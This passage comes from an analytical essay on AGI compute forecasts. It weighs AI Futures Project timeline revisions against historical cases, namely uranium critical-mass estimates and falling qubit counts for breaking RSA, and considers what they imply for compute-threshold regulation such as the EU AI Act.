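Its weakness is the choice of task length. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether completing month-long tasks 80% of the time would be enough, or whether the tasks would need to be 100 years long. If task lengths double every four months, as they had recently, the longer requirement adds about three and a half years. The shape of the trend matters more. Kokotajlo's settings assumed that each doubling takes less time than the last, and replacing that with a steady rate moved the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder back five years, to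 2034.

In December 2025 the group announced that its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. With the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that early AI would speed up research less. This included correcting a mistake in the old model, which had treated each software improvement as no harder to find than the one before. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the compute that experiments need added about another. The last year came from other settings, mostly for how fast task lengths would grow. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

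Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two forecasters used the same model but still disagreed by two years, which gives some idea of how much the dates depend on their choice of inputs.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, and that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. By these estimates, the uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

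Raising the final uplift in this calculation from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the wait. Today's uplift matters much more, and nobody knows it well. Staff at Anthropic estimated 4 in an internal survey, which would cut the wait to 13 months. The lowest figure from a METR study was 1.04, which would lengthen it to nearly four years with the same doubling time. METR thought this figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

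All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than if different people had made the three estimates. The same forecasters chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Which revisions changed the requirement?

Most of the large changes in forecast AGI dates came from new assumptions about the speed of progress rather than new estimates of the compute required. Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the requirement but added the effect of AI on research, which brought the date forward by about a decade. Crox corrected the growth rates and brought it forward by another thirteen years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, mostly because it expected slower progress. In mid-2026, it added two new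 methods for estimating the requirement, and its dates hardly changed.

The requirement has so little influence because effective compute grows so quickly. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, making the requirement ten times larger delays AGI by about one year. At the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra expected, the same change delays it by nearly two. Cotra's short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is still almost seven years at the faster rate, so Alexander goes too far when he says that the choice between them hardly matters.

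In physical FLOP, however, the requirement has fallen a great deal, although the anchor has not changed since Cotra set it in 2020. At the forecast rate of algorithmic progress, training a medium-horizon model in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, some 10,000 times the largest run Epoch AI thought possible by then. At the measured rate, it would take about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, less than three times that run.

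Both ways of counting assume that effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, determines what a model can do. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea of summarizing training compute in a single number like this "increasingly fraught". Two models with the same training compute can differ widely in ability if one learned from better tasks or has longer to work on each answer. The group still calculates effective compute, but since mid-2026 its website has defaulted to an index that combines models' scores on many tests.

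## What do the uranium estimates imply for estimates of AGI's compute?

The history of the uranium estimates is a reason to put wider margins around any estimate of AGI's compute, particularly on the low side. It doesn't give us a better central estimate, because we can't tell from a single case in physics how likely it is that an AGI could be trained with much less compute, or how much less.

Four narrower inferences are more useful. First, an estimate of what a known method needs doesn't set a lower limit on what an unknown method needs. Second, when an estimate multiplies several inputs, their errors compound. Third, a sudden downward revision may go too far. Fourth, insiders may keep the new figure secret. There are objections to each inference, and they are stronger for some than for others.

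### What earlier comparisons were about

Many people compare AI with nuclear weapons, but usually to make a different point. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly liken the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, to the birth of the bomb. They look for lessons in the Manhattan Project and the brief American nuclear monopoly. *Notes on Dark Sun*, about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, finds parallels in the race with a communist rival, leaked secrets and scarce computing power.

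*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), from the research group AI Impacts, separates two comparisons that people often confuse. The first is about the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace attributes this jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no natural source in between, and sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The second is about a single pile of uranium, which does little as it grows until it reaches critical mass and then reacts faster than the people who assembled it can act. Writers such as Yudkowsky have the second comparison in mind when they suggest that AI might start to improve itself very quickly once it passes some level of ability.

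Physicists' estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 changed between 1939 and 1945, but the critical mass itself was 46 kg throughout. Similarly, a sudden drop in the estimated compute for AGI would not mean that AI was about to improve suddenly.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the cost of a bomb was the product of two very uncertain numbers, the critical mass and the effort needed to separate the isotopes. But his main lesson for AI from that part of the history is about spying rather than estimates. He expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

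The computer scientist Boaz Barak raises the main objection to comparing the estimates in *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* (2023). He argues that several physicists worked out the critical mass with pen and paper before anyone had built anything, while nobody can predict that way what future AI systems will be able to do. He complains that people sometimes fill the gap with opinion polls and dubious calculations, which he calls "cargo cult science".

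Barak is right that no accepted formula links compute to general intelligence and that there are no constants for a laboratory to measure. But he gives the physicists too much credit. They had a good formula in 1939, and the first two people to apply it to pure uranium-235 were still off by a factor of 77 because they used a bad value for one constant. Without either a formula or constants, estimates of AGI's compute could easily be further off. His objection does mean there is no reason to assume that the error will be in the same direction.

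Another objection is that uranium is a selected case. People retell the story because the estimate fell so far, and few would write about an estimate that turned out about right. Nobody has a fair sample of technologies that would show how often the required resources fell a thousandfold, so the uranium case can show that such a drop is possible but not how often to expect one.

### Does an estimate for a known method limit an unknown one?

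An estimate of the compute that a working method needs is an upper limit on what AGI requires, because another method might need less. Similarly, Perrin's estimate of 40 tonnes was for natural uranium, and it set no lower limit on the mass of a bomb made from something else.

This point is easy to miss in Ord's history, which describes Perrin's figure as an estimate for uranium-235. If that were right, the later fall in the estimates would simply be the correction of a mistake.

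Perrin's figure wasn't a valid upper limit either, since natural uranium can't explode at any size. The same could be true of AGI estimates. If enlarging today's kind of model can't produce AGI, then no amount of compute is enough for that method, and the finite figures that forecasters derive for it are wrong. Forecasters who consider only whether another method might need less compute miss this possibility.

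Ord's history contains other cases. In 1940 Soviet physicists worked out that a reactor containing a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach, but they had considered only that layout. Three years later Soviet spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium, and the physicists almost immediately found a layout that made this possible. Ord also describes an isotope separation method that the wartime projects abandoned. Small teams got it working after the war with relatively minor changes, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives.

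A more recent example comes from codebreaking. RSA is a widely used encryption system whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, which in RSA-2048 is 2,048 bits long. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the factors efficiently, and researchers have spent three decades estimating how many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, it would need.

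For most of that time, the best known methods needed at least 1.5 reliable qubits for each bit of the number. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, recalls that people widely assumed the minimum was one qubit per bit, because arithmetic on a number seemed to require a register as long as the number. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces, which reduced the requirement to just over half a qubit per bit. The tradeoff seemed poor at first, because their method needed about a sixth as many qubits as the leading design but roughly 1,000 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney's 2025 design needs less than a hundredth as many of those operations as the 2024 method.

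The assumed minimum was based on the methods people knew. Estimates of AGI's compute could be wrong in the same way, and Barak gives one reason to think that today's training methods are wasteful. Training a model with N parameters on about N pieces of data takes about N² operations, because each piece of data affects every parameter. But each piece carries only a small, roughly fixed amount of information, so he thinks learning from it should not take time proportional to N. If he is right, the possible saving in compute grows with the size of the model.

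That argument suggests that waste exists, but it doesn't show how to remove it. When Frisch asked about pure uranium-235, Peierls could calculate an answer because his existing formula also applied to the new material. Nobody has a formula that covers every possible way of training an AI, so a forecaster can accept that the known method sets no lower limit and still have no idea what number to use instead.

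### Which way do the errors go?

When a forecaster multiplies uncertain inputs, the errors multiply too, by an amount that depends on whether they are independent. If two independent inputs are each typically off by a factor of ten, their product is typically off by a factor of about 26 (10^√2), because the errors sometimes cancel. If the same input is multiplied in twice, its error can't cancel, and a tenfold error becomes a hundredfold one. The critical mass was so hard to estimate because, in the simplest theory, the cross section enters three times.

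Cotra's calculation has a milder form of this problem. She used the brain's speed to set both how many operations the model performs per second of thought and, through the number of parameters, how much data it needs. If the brain is ten times faster than she assumed, both rise, and the training requirement becomes nearly a hundred times larger.

This is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on uranium being a typical case. But we can't determine from arithmetic alone whether the final figure will be too high or too low, and real estimates have moved in both directions.

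The uranium plants cost much more to build than the MAUD committee had expected, and the running cost per bomb was also higher. Ord calculates that it was $97 million, about 70 times the committee's figure of $1.4 million. This number is rough, but it shows how errors compound. Each bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had planned, so each kilogram must have cost about 12 to 14 times the forecast. Either error looks manageable alone, but both were optimistic, so together they made the total wrong by a factor of 70.

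Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated 20 million physical qubits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a design may need hundreds or thousands of them to form one reliable qubit. Gidney's 2025 estimate was under a million, with the same assumptions about the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) reduced the estimate to under 100,000 by using a more compact error-correcting code. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) estimated about 23,000 for a type of qubit that almost never makes one of the two main kinds of error.

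| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubits × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 7 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 million |
| Londe, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |

Between 2019 and 2025 the number of qubits fell at least twentyfold, but the last column shows that the product of qubits and time may hardly have changed, because the smaller machine has to run for much longer. Gidney's trade of time for qubits is still valuable, since building a large quantum computer is harder than waiting a week. But someone who followed only the qubit count would have thought the task had become twenty times easier. Training compute can be misread in the same way. A company can train a model with less compute and then let it run for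 longer before each answer, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

Londe's much lower product depends on different hardware assumptions from the other estimates. The figure of 23,000 assumes qubits that go about 100 years without one kind of error. If they go only about an hour without it, the requirement roughly doubles to 45,000. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* also gives nearly 50,000 for a simpler error-correcting code.

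The qubit estimates have fallen partly because they describe a machine on paper, so a cleverer design is enough to lower them. Researchers are still looking for better designs, now with help from AI. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes how a language model helped to cut the number of Toffolis, the most resource-intensive operations, from 2.7 billion in the 2019 design to below a billion. The MAUD committee's cost estimates were for a factory that somebody then had to build, and they rose partly because engineers ran into problems that the plan had left out.

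An estimate of AGI's compute can also move in either direction. Better algorithms lower it, and researchers can measure how fast they reduce the compute needed for existing tasks. Requirements that the forecaster forgot raise it, and nobody can measure those in advance. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision included one such requirement, the compute that AI companies need for experiments.

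### When does a downward revision overshoot?

The uranium estimate fell too far before it came back up. We can generally expect this when people choose which results to report, because they are more likely to write up a calculation if it excites them by making a hopeless project look feasible. If Frisch and Peierls had got nine tonnes, they would probably have written nothing. So the surprisingly low estimates that reach decision-makers will include a disproportionate number that are low by mistake.

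The usual remedy is to move only part of the way towards a surprising new figure. In early 1940 two values were available for the fission cross section of uranium-235, the 10 barns that Frisch and Peierls assumed and the 0.4 barns that Tuve's result implied. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is 2 barns, which gives 73 kg by Frisch and Peierls's own method. This is 1.6 times the true mass, while the two original values give answers that are wrong by factors of 77 and about 200. The result is this close partly by luck, because the method also left out scattering, but the compromise would have been sensible for someone who couldn't tell which value was better.

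The RSA estimates are a counterexample. They have fallen repeatedly since 2019, and no later paper has reversed most of the decline, probably because each estimate comes with a design that other researchers can check line by line. Researchers could check Frisch and Peierls's formula in the same way, but the error was in a constant that nobody had measured.

Even a correct design can rest on optimistic assumptions about the hardware. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, notes that Gidney's figure of under a million qubits assumes a grid in which every qubit works. Real chips have defective qubits, and working around them takes extra ones, so the practical requirement may be higher than the published one, although the design is sound.

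The evidence for a revision to an AGI compute estimate matters more than the revision's size. If researchers train a model to the same score with a tenth of the compute, they have demonstrated the saving, at least for that score. If somebody argues that 10^14 FLOP per second is enough to run an AGI because the brain needs only one operation per signal, the figure rests on an unmeasured constant, much like the 10 barns in the uranium estimate, and needs a larger correction towards older estimates than a demonstrated saving does.

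AI researchers can also run small trials, which Los Alamos couldn't do because less than a critical mass gives no explosion. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks quantum computing has the same problem. In a comment under *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026), he compared asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. Small AI models already do something useful, and a company can try a new training method on them before paying for a large run. A mistaken claim that a method saves compute should therefore be discovered sooner than the error of 1940 was, unless the method saves compute in small models but not in large ones.

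### Could insiders know a lower figure?

Frisch and Peierls sent their estimate to the government and did not publish it. At the end of 2025, Aaronson used their example in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* to warn that the people who estimate how many qubits it takes to break real codes will at some point stop publishing, and might already have stopped.

A partial case followed in March 2026, when Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the codes that protect Bitcoin, nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. They withheld the designs and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone has a solution without revealing it. One of them, Gidney, later said in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*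 (2026) that he had found the main improvement, which cut the resources needed for such attacks tenfold, about a year before June 2026. So for most of a year the public estimate was far too high, and a few people knew it. Part of the delay was ordinary, since Gidney often takes months to write up a result, and part came from colleagues who doubted that publishing was wise.

The designs stayed secret for only two months after the announcement. Schrottenloher matched the result by piecing together ideas from the group's earlier papers. Gidney had expected something like this, because announcing that a solution exists draws attention to the problem and shows others that the search is worthwhile. Ord makes a similar point about the bomb, saying that one of the most important secrets was that it could work at all. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that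 it could.

Institutions that announce nothing can keep a secret for much longer. PostQuantum's *The Coming CRQC Blackout* reports that a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised the method now called RSA in 1973, and that the agency kept it classified until 1997. IBM discovered a powerful codebreaking technique in 1974 but kept it secret at the American government's request, and outsiders didn't rediscover it until the late 1980s. The selection objection works in reverse here, because historians can count only the secrets that eventually came out. The known cases therefore probably understate how often insiders have known more than the public.

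The British figure was secret from the public and most physicists, but a rival government learned it. In September 1941, about two months after the committee finished the MAUD report, a Soviet spy passed a summary of it to Moscow.

Outsiders already lack much of the information they would need to estimate AGI's compute requirement. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new models in 2023 but has training compute figures for only 44. If companies also keep their best algorithms secret, outside estimates of how fast the requirement is falling will tend to be too low.

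But an AI company can't have a secret figure for AGI's compute the way the British government had one for the critical mass, because its researchers have no formula to calculate it with. They may know that a new method cuts compute tenfold for the models they have tried, or that an internal model is further ahead than people think. That would improve their forecast, but it wouldn't tell them how much more compute AGI needs. They would learn the true requirement only by building an AGI.

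Outsiders should also be careful about using rumours to fill in what they don't know. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the code behind Google's zero-knowledge proof to forge a proof of an attack that needed none of the resource-intensive operations. Google's result was genuine, and the company fixed the bugs, but the episode shows how hard it is to judge a low figure when the reasoning is hidden. The possibility of secret progress is a reason to allow for lower requirements in general, but it isn't evidence for any particular figure.

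### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much these considerations could change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that training an AGI takes about 10^30 FLOP, and that the base-10 logarithm of the requirement is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. If the largest run anyone can afford is 10^28 FLOP, it is one standard deviation below the mean, so the chance that it is enough is 16%.

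Now suppose the forecaster accepts that an unknown method might exist and gives a 20% chance to one that is a thousand times cheaper. In that case the middle estimate is 10^27, and the chance that 10^28 is enough is 69%. The overall chance is

0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 69% = 27%

The forecaster should also allow for forgotten requirements, as in the MAUD committee's costs. Give a 20% chance to a requirement a hundred times higher than the original one, with a middle estimate of 10^32. The affordable run then has only a 2% chance of being enough. If the cheaper method and the higher requirement can't both occur, the overall chance becomes

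0.6 × 16% + 0.2 × 69% + 0.2 × 2% = 24%

The two adjustments are equally probable, but the upward one cancels only about a quarter of the increase from the downward one. Even if the higher requirement were a thousand times the original, to match the size of the reduction, the result would fall only to 23%. This is because the original chance was only 16%, so a pessimistic scenario can lower it by at most 16 percentage points, while an optimistic one can raise it by up to 84.

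This depends on the forecaster's starting probability. If the largest affordable run were 10^32, the original chance would be 84%, and the same two adjustments would lower it to 80%. Unknown methods and forgotten requirements both make a forecast less certain, which raises a low probability and lowers a high one.

The forecast can also allow for overshoot. Suppose the forecaster has heard of a thousandfold saving but suspects that the claim is exaggerated by a factor of 77, as the 1940 figure was. The saving would then be about 13-fold. With a 20% chance of a saving that size and no upward adjustment, the overall chance is 19% instead of 27%, which removes most of the increase.

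The 20% is the weakest part of the example. The uranium case can't justify it, because one selected case doesn't give a frequency, and the handful of other cases above can't justify it either. The adjustment also risks counting the same doubt twice. A forecaster who chose a spread of two orders of magnitude may already have allowed for unknown methods, and should then keep the 16%. The adjustment is right only for someone whose range describes the uncertainty within one method, as each of Cotra's anchors does.

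### Rules with a fixed compute threshold

Some rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Regulators like such thresholds because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

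A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a range from 61 to 528 depending on investment. It concluded that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

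The uranium case suggests a problem with raising the threshold. A threshold in physical FLOP assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous ability will never fall below it, but better algorithms keep lowering that amount. At the roughly threefold yearly improvement measured for language models, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP about two years later, and a rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would not cover the new model.

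So using one threshold to cover only the few largest models would conflict with using it to keep covering the same level of ability. The first aim would require regulators to raise the threshold as fast as the largest runs grow, which is 4.6-fold a year in Epoch AI's middle projection, while the second would require them to lower it about threefold a year. After three years, the two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of about 2,600.

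The gap would open suddenly if someone discovered a method that needs less compute. In the invented example, the original forecast gives a 0.6% chance that an AGI needs less than 10^25 FLOP and could therefore escape the European threshold. Including both the possibility of such a method and the higher requirement raises that chance to about 3.6%, nearly six times the original, whereas the same adjustments raised the chance at 10^28 FLOP by half. A regulator who relies on a low threshold to catch everything dangerous is relying on the low end of the distribution, where the possibility of an unknown method matters most and estimates based on known methods are least informative.

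Compute thresholds still have a use. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for ability, and a large run is a good reason to look more closely at a model built by known methods. But a run below the threshold is weak evidence of safety. A rule could keep compute as one trigger and add a second based on what a model can do in tests, so that it still covers a developer who finds a method that needs much less compute.
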